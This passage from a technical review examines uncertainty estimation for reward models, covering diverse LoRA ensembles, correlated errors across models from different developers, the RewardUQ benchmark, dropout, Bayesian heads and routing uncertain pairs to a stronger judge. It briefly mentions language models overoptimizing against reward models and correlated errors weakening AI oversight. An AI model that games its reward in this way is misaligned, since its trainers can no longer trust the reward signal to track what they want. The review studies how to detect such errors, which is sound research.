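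Both experiments would take this team little extra compute, because the judge scored every response before the selection began. Writing the responses took about 600 GPU-hours and judging them another 600, but a pass through the selection loop took only 32. The team could also use the stored scores to run a version of Gleave and Irving's oracle test, with the judge as the oracle.

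## Training the members to differ

A developer with only one pretrained network can still try to make the reward models built from it differ more. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a term to the training loss that favors ensemble members with different weights. The ensemble's predictions were slightly more accurate with one pretrained network and equally accurate with another. It is much less clear that the members' disagreement became a better guide to their errors.

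### Cheap members from low-rank adapters

Zhai and colleagues built their members from adapters. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W₀. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W₀ and learns the change as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W₀ has 16.8 million weights and the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapter changes nothing at first.

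If each member is a LoRA adapter, all the members can share one stored copy of the backbone. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) reports that a copy of LLaMA-13b takes up 25 GB and loads in about 6 seconds, while an adapter for it takes up 30 MB and loads in 0.1 seconds. On multiple-choice questions, ensembles of five adapters were usually more accurate and better calibrated than single adapters.

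Wang and colleagues relied on the random starting values of A to make the members differ. Zhai and colleagues found that this didn't give satisfactory uncertainty estimates. They suspect that adapters make the members even more alike than full fine-tuning does, because each member learns only a small update to the same network.

Experiments on images disagree about whether adapters vary less than fully fine-tuned networks. *ST-LoRA* (2026) reports that they do under the same training, though altering the training images narrowed the gap. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) found more variety among adapters. On a task with 100 classes, combining 16 networks raised accuracy by about the same amount with adapters (from 79.6% to 82.5%) as with full fine-tuning (from 76.6% to 79.8%). A higher adapter rank may also increase variety. In *POETS* (2026), raising the rank from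 16 to 256 made the members more varied, though they were language models rather than reward models.

### A loss term for different weights

Zhai and colleagues stack the A matrices of all N members into one matrix with N × r rows. If every member has the same A, the stack has rank r at most. If all the rows point in independent directions, it has rank N × r. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they use the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along different directions. They divide this by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so that larger weights alone don't count as diversity. Written as a loss to minimize, the objective is

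total loss = preference loss − λ × (nuclear norm / Frobenius norm)

where λ sets the strength of the diversity term, which is an average over the adapted matrices.

Take two members with adapters of rank 1 and inputs with two coordinates:

| | Aligned adapters | Differing adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1's row | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Member 2's row | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Singular values of the stack | 1.41 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
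| Nuclear norm | 1.41 | 2 |
| Frobenius norm | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Ratio | 1 | 1.41 |

The two aligned members both use only the first coordinate, while the two differing members each use a different coordinate. The diversity term makes the differing pair's loss 0.41λ lower than the aligned pair's.

Different weights don't guarantee different predictions. The differing members can still give every response the same reward if both coordinates always rise and fall together, perhaps because both track response length. The term also leaves out B, which determines how each member uses the features that A extracts.

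The term may also have little diversity left to add, because random rows with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles to each other. For five members of rank 8 with d = 4,096, the ratio starts at more than 99% of its maximum. The term can stop the A matrices from becoming more alike during training, but it can hardly make them more different than they were at the start.

### Did the uncertainty estimate improve?

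Zhai and colleagues used two backbones. A small OPT model learned from Reddit summaries that a larger reward model had labeled, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters learned from human preferences between an assistant's replies. The ensembles had five members:

| Backbone | Reward model | Accuracy | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Single, fully fine-tuned | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| OPT | Adapter ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
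| OPT | Adapter ensemble with diversity term | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 | Single, fully fine-tuned | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Llama 2 | Adapter ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Llama 2 | Adapter ensemble with diversity term | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The diversity term made practically no difference with OPT and added one percentage point of accuracy with Llama 2.

The calibration figures are hard to trust. The paper's formula groups pairs by how far the preferred response leads in reward, so predictions are all correct in bins where this lead is positive and all wrong in bins where it is negative. A perfectly calibrated model that predicted 0.7 on every pair would therefore get an error of 0.3 instead of zero. More confident models get lower errors, whether or not they are right. The formula also can't give a value above 0.5, so the figure of 0.515 suggests a further problem.

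Even a sound calibration measure would test only the ensemble's average prediction. The one test of disagreement among the members measured the standard deviation of their rewards as reinforcement learning moved a language model away from its starting point. The standard deviation rose more steadily with the diversity term than without it. Without the term, it rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, after which it barely distinguished good responses from those of overoptimized models.

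That is mildly encouraging, but distance from the starting model isn't the same as error. Each ensemble also trained its own language model, so the two curves come from different responses. Zhai and colleagues didn't measure the rank correlation between disagreement and error, or use disagreement to choose labels.

The results for the final language model don't show whether training the members to differ improved the uncertainty estimates either. Training on the diverse ensemble's average reward still led to overoptimization, which stopped when the team subtracted a penalty for uncertainty. The resulting model also beat one trained with a single reward model, but the two setups differed in the adapters, the ensemble, the penalty and the diversity term.

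The preference loss applies to the members' average reward, not to each member separately. Two members that predict margins of 4 and −2 for a pair have the same loss as two that both predict 1. The labels therefore don't force the members to agree, even on pairs they have trained on, which makes their disagreement harder to interpret. By contrast, heads with random prior networks each have to fit the labels, so their agreement is a sign that the data cover a pair.

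### Disagreement where the members are right

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues trained 574 ensembles, mostly of image classifiers, with four loss terms that could encourage or discourage disagreement among the members' predictions. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. With large networks, it made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On the ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 70.2% when disagreement was encouraged most strongly.

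The reason is that most of the added disagreement fell on images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. Suppose two members both give the right answer a probability of 0.95. Neither probability can exceed 1, so they can move far apart only if one member becomes less confident. At 0.95 and 0.55, their average is 0.75 and the ensemble's loss rises from 0.05 to 0.29. To avoid this, the term would have to raise disagreement only where the ensemble would be wrong, and a method that could do that would already be a perfect error detector. Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by all the members can't be detected from their scores alone, so a term that depends only on those scores can't target it.

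Reward models may lose less accuracy than image classifiers do when ensemble members are trained to differ. Rewards have no upper limit, so two members' margins can change from 3 and 3 to 1 and 5 without changing the average. Abe and colleagues found that encouraging disagreement could help large ensembles on regression tasks, where outputs are also unbounded. Reward models are also right on only about 70% of preference pairs, so they have fewer confident, correct predictions to spoil. Zhai and colleagues found no loss of accuracy, which is consistent with this.

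A diversity term that preserves accuracy can still hurt active learning, because it may raise disagreement more on some pairs than on others and so spoil their ranking. Suppose the variance is 0.01 on every pair the ensemble gets right and 0.04 on every pair it gets wrong, which separates them perfectly. If the diversity term adds a random amount, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1, to each pair's variance, a pair the ensemble gets wrong will rank above one it gets right only about 76% of the time.

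It makes more sense to train the members to disagree on unlabeled pairs unlike those in the training data, while still training each member to fit the labels. Abe and colleagues note that training with extra data is one of the few settings where earlier work reported gains from diversity.

### Different data, starting points and settings

Developers can also make members differ by training them on different labels. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes five small GPT-2 reward models, each trained on a different 90% of a set of dialogue preferences. Their predicted probabilities had an average standard deviation of only 0.039, although the ensemble got 34% of the test labels wrong. Label noise must account for some of those errors, but training samples that overlap this much are unlikely to produce very different members.

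Training each member on a smaller sample of the data reduces the overlap between members. *POETS* used a bootstrap that gives each example a different random weight for each member, and the ensemble was less varied without it. Five members could even train on five separate fifths of the data, but each would be less accurate. Stiennon and colleagues reported that accuracy rises by 1.1 percentage points per doubling of the data, which implies that each member would lose about 2.6 points.

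Another option is the penalty that DeepMind's 2024 experiment used to hold each head near its own random starting weights. *RewardUQ* also applies it to adapters, where it should work differently. An adapter's B matrix starts at zero, so an adapter at its starting weights doesn't change the backbone, whatever its A matrix contains. A strong penalty would therefore make the adapters behave alike, and the members would differ only in their random linear heads.

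Varying the architecture or training method doesn't reduce accuracy if all the members are equally good. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 trained networks. Ensembles of mixed designs did slightly better than ensembles of one design with the same average performance, but using stronger networks helped far more, even though they disagreed less. Accuracy also depends on which layers are trained. In Mühlematter and colleagues' test, an ensemble that trained only the last layer reached 73.4% accuracy, below a single fully fine-tuned network.

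Members could also share part of their pretraining. If five networks shared the first 80% of a run and trained separately for the rest, they would need 1.8 times the compute of one run instead of 5 times. Separate pretraining made T5 reward models differ more usefully, but no one seems to have tested how early the networks must split. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network tend to stay in the same loss basin, so networks that split late might not differ much.

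### Members from different developers

Many companies have already pretrained their own models, so a developer could build each member on a different company's model. Some evidence suggests that errors specific to one backbone would then show up as disagreement between members. Christian and colleagues traced the different values of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to the pretrained networks. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, whichever preference data they learned from.

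Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

On the first leaderboard, accuracy mattered much more to how often models agreed than sharing a developer did. Sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On the second, sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing an architecture added 7.6, and higher accuracy added 5. Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. One model from Google and one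 from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and using a different architecture may not reverse it.

Preference judgments are closer to what reward models do. Hossain and colleagues found that ten judges built from five small open models carried as much independent information as 3.5 judges with unrelated errors. Adding a copy of a judge trained with a new seed added only as much information as 0.11 of an independent judge. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right on about 92% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they carried only as much information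 as 1.4 independent judges.

Wrong reference labels could explain much of that last correlation, because all the judges that answer a mislabeled pair correctly appear to make the same mistake. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge made unrelated mistakes on another 4% of pairs, the measured correlation would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the small models, but those models were already wrong far more often than the judges.

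Mixing strong and weak models adds more variety. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that the errors of a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge were more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

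A panel of models can help find errors even when its vote is less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about nine tenths of the questions the vote got wrong, at least one model disagreed and was right. Such disagreement would help in choosing labels if it were much rarer on questions the vote got right.

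Some errors are shared by every model, so disagreement between models can't reveal them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would produce less than one such item. Using models from several companies should therefore expose more errors than using new seeds, but probably not the most widely shared ones. It may also help less as the models improve.

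### The cost of five members

Suppose a developer wants five reward models with 13 billion parameters each and already has one pretrained network. The table uses Wang and colleagues' storage figures and assumes small heads like those in DeepMind's 2024 experiment:

| Source of the members | New pretraining runs | Trained parameters | Storage | Backbone passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | 4 | 65 billion | 125 GB | 5 |
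| Different companies' models | 0 | 65 billion | 125 GB | 5 |
| Full fine-tuning of one backbone | 0 | 65 billion | 125 GB | 5 |
| Adapters | 0 | 30 million | 25.2 GB | 5 |
| Heads on a frozen backbone | 0 | 3.4 million | 25 GB | 1 |

Pretraining each member separately takes far more compute than the rest of its training. If one pretraining run processes a trillion tokens and 100,000 preference pairs contain 100 million tokens, pretraining a member processes 10,000 times as much text as one pass of fine-tuning.

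Adapters save memory more than training time. Mühlematter and colleagues' ensemble of 16 adapters had about 14 times fewer parameters than the fully fine-tuned ensemble and used 9 times less memory when making predictions, but took about as long to train. Each adapter changes the backbone's internal calculations, so every member needs its own pass, whereas members that differ only in their heads can share one. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that would take up about 90 GB as separate copies, but that can share a backbone and return all ten scores in one pass.

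Building an ensemble from different companies' models takes about as much compute as fully fine-tuning five copies of one network, and its members at least differ in their pretraining.

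## Heads, adapters, dropout and a Bayesian layer tested side by side

Most studies of reward-model uncertainty test only one method, and each study uses its own backbone, data and measure of success, so it is hard to tell which method works best. *RewardUQ*, which a team at ETH Zurich published in February 2026, tested four methods using the same procedure. No method was consistently best, and the choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method.

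Two of the four methods are ensembles. One has 20 small heads on a frozen backbone, and the other has eight low-rank adapters, each with a linear head. The third method applies Monte Carlo dropout to a language model fine-tuned with DPO. DPO implies a reward equal to a constant times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model. Switching off random units of the embedding 20 times gives 20 versions of this reward. These three methods use the standard deviation of the rewards as the uncertainty u. The fourth method, a Bayesian linear head, calculates u from a single head.

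### Uncertainty without disagreement

A linear head with weights θ gives a response with embedding z the reward θᵀz. The Bayesian version starts from a prior in which each weight is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/λ. The uncertainty follows in four steps:

1. The negative log-probability of the weights, given the labels, is the total preference loss plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, up to a constant. Training finds the weights that minimize it.
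2. Near its minimum, this function is approximately a quadratic bowl. The matrix H of its second derivatives describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction.
3. A quadratic negative log-probability corresponds to a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹. Using it in place of the true distribution is called the Laplace approximation.
4. The reward is a weighted sum of these normally distributed weights, so its variance is zᵀH⁻¹z.

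The uncertainty is the square root of that variance:

u = sqrt(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Let d be the difference between the embeddings of a pair's two responses, and p the predicted preference probability. The second derivative of the pair's loss is p(1 − p)ddᵀ, which gives

H = sum of p(1 − p) × ddᵀ + λI

*RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which changes whenever the weights do. Keeping it would mean recomputing the whole sum after every update during active learning.

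Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates, λ is 1, and the training data contain 99 pairs with d = (1, 0) and three with d = (0, 1):

| | Well covered, z = (1, 0) | Poorly covered, z = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry of H in that direction | 99 + 1 = 100 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Variance, zᵀH⁻¹z | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty u | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| u with the factor p(1 − p), if every p is 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

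Fully trained linear heads with the same penalty would agree on both embeddings. The Bayesian head avoids this problem because it measures how tightly the data constrain the weights, not how much several trained heads differ.

The last row of the table shows the effect of leaving out p(1 − p). Since this factor is never more than 0.25, omitting it makes u too small by a factor of two or more wherever the data dominate the prior. It also removes the labels from the formula, which then measures only how well the training pairs cover each direction of the embedding. A developer could compute that before paying for any labels. The pair with the most uncertain margin is then the one that most increases the determinant of H. Shen and colleagues found that a determinant rule of this kind selected worse training data than one that kept the factor.

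The Bayesian head still depends on the backbone's features. If two responses have the same embedding, d is zero, and so is the head's estimated uncertainty about which response is better.

*RewardUQ* computes u for each response separately, which causes a less obvious problem. Suppose the embeddings had a third coordinate that encoded only the topic of the prompt. It would be the same for both responses in every pair, so every d would be zero there and the data would never constrain its weight. Two responses with embeddings (1, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 3) would then each have an uncertainty of about 3, although the uncertainty about their margin would be only 0.1. Real embeddings won't separate topic from quality so cleanly, but some of the measured uncertainty may concern a part of the reward that doesn't affect the preference.

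### The ranking score

*RewardUQ* gives each response an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where r is the predicted reward. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The ranking score adds credit for confident predictions that are right and subtracts a penalty for confident ones that are wrong:

score = (confident and right) / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − (confident and wrong) / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

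Without the 0.2 terms, the score would compare only how often right and wrong predictions are confident, regardless of accuracy. Replacing 0.2 with 1 would put much more weight on accuracy. The team chose 0.2 as a compromise between the two.

The score mixes several things, as an example with 1,000 pairs shows. Model A is perfectly calibrated and predicts a probability of 0.9 for half the pairs and 0.6 for the other half. Model B is more accurate.

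| | Model A, u = 0 everywhere | Model A, same u everywhere | Model B, u = 0 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 750 | 750 | 850 |
| Wrong | 250 | 250 | 150 |
| Confident and right | 750 | 450 | 850 |
| Confident and wrong | 250 | 50 | 150 |
| Credit | 0.938 | 0.563 | 0.966 |
| Penalty | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.469 |
| Ranking score | 0.313 | 0.438 | 0.497 |

In the middle column, every response has the same u, large enough that only the pairs at 0.9 count as confident. This u contains no information about which pairs have high epistemic uncertainty, but the score rises from 0.313 to 0.438 because predictions with large margins are more often right. Model B scores even higher without an uncertainty estimate. A high ranking score is therefore weak evidence that u tracks epistemic uncertainty.

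The scale of u also affects the score. The team set β to 2 for the heads and dropout but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Changing β leaves the order of the uncertainties unchanged, so it wouldn't affect a rank correlation with error, but it changes which predictions count as confident.

### What mattered most was the backbone

The team used general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters as backbones, along with Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are versions of Qwen 3 already trained as reward models. Adapters and dropout need more computation, so the team tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. Training used three public preference data sets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000). The final tests used RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

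*RewardUQ* plots the ranking scores without tabulating them, but it describes the order of the methods. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The team had tuned every method on UltraFeedback, so the ensemble of heads may depend more on careful tuning than the Bayesian head does.

On general-purpose backbones, adapters and dropout did better than the two methods that keep the backbone frozen. They can adjust the backbone's features to the task, while the frozen methods depend on those features already being good. Fine-tuning could therefore explain dropout's result, so the result is not particular evidence that dropout itself measures uncertainty well.

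The frozen methods gained most from the Skywork backbones, which improved both accuracy and the share of predictions that were confident and right. *RewardUQ*'s project page lists this effect first among its findings. A better backbone reduces the shared error, which would raise the ranking score even if the uncertainty estimates were no better. Reusing a Skywork backbone takes few resources, but it helps little if the task differs from anything in the preference pairs that Skywork's developers used.

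Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the team attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, the rate of confident wrong predictions fell more slowly than the rate of confident right ones rose. The calibration plots are more mixed. The 0.6-billion-parameter model mostly predicted probabilities near 0.5 but was slightly overconfident in its more extreme predictions. The ensemble of heads failed most clearly at scale, with its bounds becoming much less reliable on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

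The methods otherwise differed little in calibration. Their expected calibration error generally stayed below 0.10. Another measure, for the upper and lower bounds on each preference probability, stayed below 0.04. This second measure penalizes only bounds that are too narrow, so a method that always gave a range from 0 to 1 would get a perfect score.

*RewardUQ* deliberately tests the uncertainty estimates in isolation, without using them to choose what to label. It includes no separately pretrained ensemble members. It also doesn't report a rank correlation between u and error, so we can't tell whether the Bayesian head would exceed the correlation of 0.36 that Gleave and Irving measured. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used an ensemble of heads on a Skywork backbone, a setup these results support, but choosing pairs by uncertainty alone brought no clear gain over choosing them at random.

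### Dropout against random selection

The dropout method in *RewardUQ* comes from *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023), which used it to choose prompts. At each step, the system considered 96 prompts and kept the 32 with the widest gap between optimistic and pessimistic estimates of how well the best response would do. For each of these prompts, it took the response with the highest optimistic estimate and paired it with a random one. GPT-4o-mini labeled the pairs, and the language model trained on them with DPO.

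Mehta and colleagues compared active selection with random selection in eight combinations of models and data sets, using GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. Active selection did better, especially late in training, and the paper reports gains of more than 13% over baseline methods. But they describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could do only a few repeated runs.

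Even a reliable gain would not show how much dropout contributed, because the active system chose both the prompts and one response by its optimistic estimates, while the baseline chose everything at random. Training on responses that the model already expects to do well might help even if the uncertainty estimates are poor. In experiments on small artificial problems, the team tested a version with random prompts and optimistic choices of response, and the full method beat it, but the main experiments with language models did not include this version.

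A further experiment, using Llama-7B and existing preference data, tested a rule that selected the prompts whose responses had the most variable log-probabilities under dropout. The team's own rule, which uses the gap between the bounds for the best available response, did better than both this rule and random choice, though again with few runs. As in DeepMind's 2024 experiment, focusing on uncertainty about the best response seems to have helped.

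Mehta and colleagues also checked the uncertainty estimates directly on 20,560 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Incorrect answers had the highest variance under dropout. Correct answers had lower variance, except where the model preferred a blank answer. They conclude that the variance is at least correlated with the model's knowledge.

However, some of this pattern would appear even if dropout affected every answer equally. Suppose it shifts an answer's score, relative to the alternatives, up or down by 0.5. If the answer has a probability of 0.99, its log-probability changes by only about 0.005, because it is already close to its maximum of zero. If the answer has a probability of 0.1, the change is about 0.45. The same shift therefore produces more variance for unlikely answers, and a model trained on correct answers usually assigns lower probabilities to incorrect ones. A fairer check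 would compare right and wrong answers that have the same probability under the model.

Mehta and colleagues say that dropout and epistemic neural networks performed comparably in their early trials, and that they chose dropout because it needs less memory.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can also use uncertainty to decide when not to rely on the reward model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 is far more accurate than the reward model on hard pairs, but also far slower.

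Their reward model reads both responses together and predicts the margin directly, so its output contains no arbitrary constant. The output also contains no separate uncertainty about the topic, unlike the Bayesian head's output in the example above.

The uncertainty comes from a variant of that head. The model passes the embedding of the pair through 4,096 random cosine functions before the final linear layer, then computes the same kind of matrix H, but with the factor p(1 − p). The cosines make the uncertainty depend on distance from the training pairs, so this layer can assign high uncertainty to an unfamiliar combination of familiar features, which a plain linear head would treat as well covered. The method needs only one trained model and one pass per input.

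Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a harder set in which the style of a response can be misleading. They compared sending the most uncertain pairs with sending the same number of random ones:

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
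| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Routing by uncertainty beat random routing at every threshold. On RewardBench, using uncertainty to choose 42.5% of the pairs to send to the judge achieved 86% of the gain from sending them all, compared with 36% for random routing. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but in about 540 seconds, uncertainty-based routing still reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for random routing.

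This is direct evidence that a single model's uncertainty can be used to find its errors, but the correlation was modest. Xu and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻²⁹ for RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ for RM-Bench. With 2,985 and 11,943 pairs, those p-values correspond to rank correlations of only about −0.2 between uncertainty and accuracy. These correlations aren't comparable with Gleave and Irving's 0.36 because they use yes-or-no outcomes instead of known probabilities, which limits how strong they can be.

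Much of the gain on RM-Bench came from math and code. The reward model was right on 59.5% of math pairs and 54.2% of code pairs, while the judge was right on 95.7% and 87.8%. Sending all the math and code pairs to the judge, and no others, would have raised the average to 85.5%, compared with 81.9% from uncertainty-based routing, though possibly with more calls. The uncertainty estimate may therefore have worked partly by detecting subjects that were rare in the training data, which is useful but easier than finding errors among ordinary conversations. On chat, sending uncertain pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 67.1% to 73.2%, while sending random pairs raised it to 70.1%.

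The benefits were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the combined system to train an assistant. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the assistant won 28.1% of comparisons when trained without the judge, 26.5% to 28.5% with random routing and 28.9% to 29.8% with uncertainty-based routing. The confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, random routing did slightly better at the highest threshold and worse at the other two.

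Routing is also a less demanding use of an uncertainty estimate than active learning. The judge's verdict replaces one prediction and immediately corrects it if it was wrong, whereas a training label has to improve predictions on other pairs as well. Xu and colleagues did not train the reward model on the judge's verdicts, although they suggest it as a natural next step.

### Tracking a few directions in weight space

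A September 2026 method places the uncertainty inside the network instead of in a final layer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* starts by training one reward network on a small set of labels and recording how its weights move. From these movements it finds 200 directions that capture most of the change. The method then treats the network's position along those directions as uncertain and keeps everything else fixed:

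weights = starting weights + A × position

where each column of A is one direction. A covariance matrix for 5,000 weights has 25 million entries, while one for 200 directions has 40,000.

Each new label updates the estimated position and its covariance through an extended Kalman filter, a standard way of tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The method does not revisit earlier labels, whereas an ensemble retrains every member on all of them. A developer can draw any number of reward models from the resulting distribution and compute BALD from their predictions.

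The main experiments covered 12 tasks in which simulated robots walked, twirled a pen or moved through a maze, with 60 labels per task and reward networks of two 64-unit layers. None of the paper's tasks involves language. The method matched or beat ensembles, dropout and two other approaches at predicting held-out preferences, and ran about five times as fast as the ensembles. It kept its lead when every method used five sampled models, so its larger number of samples doesn't explain the result. BALD was the only selection rule with which all five methods did at least as well as random choice. When the labels came from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods predicted preferences well, which the paper attributes to differences between the annotators.

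The paper says it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of foundation models. Storage is one obstacle, since A has one row for every weight and one column for every direction. With 8 billion parameters and 200 directions, A would contain 1.6 trillion numbers. Applying the method only to a low-rank adapter would make A small enough to store.

The sampled models would also share errors. They all have the same starting weights and can vary only along the same 200 directions, so they all keep any error that none of those directions can correct. But the directions can run through every layer, so the method can represent some uncertainty about the features themselves, which a Bayesian head on a frozen backbone can't do.
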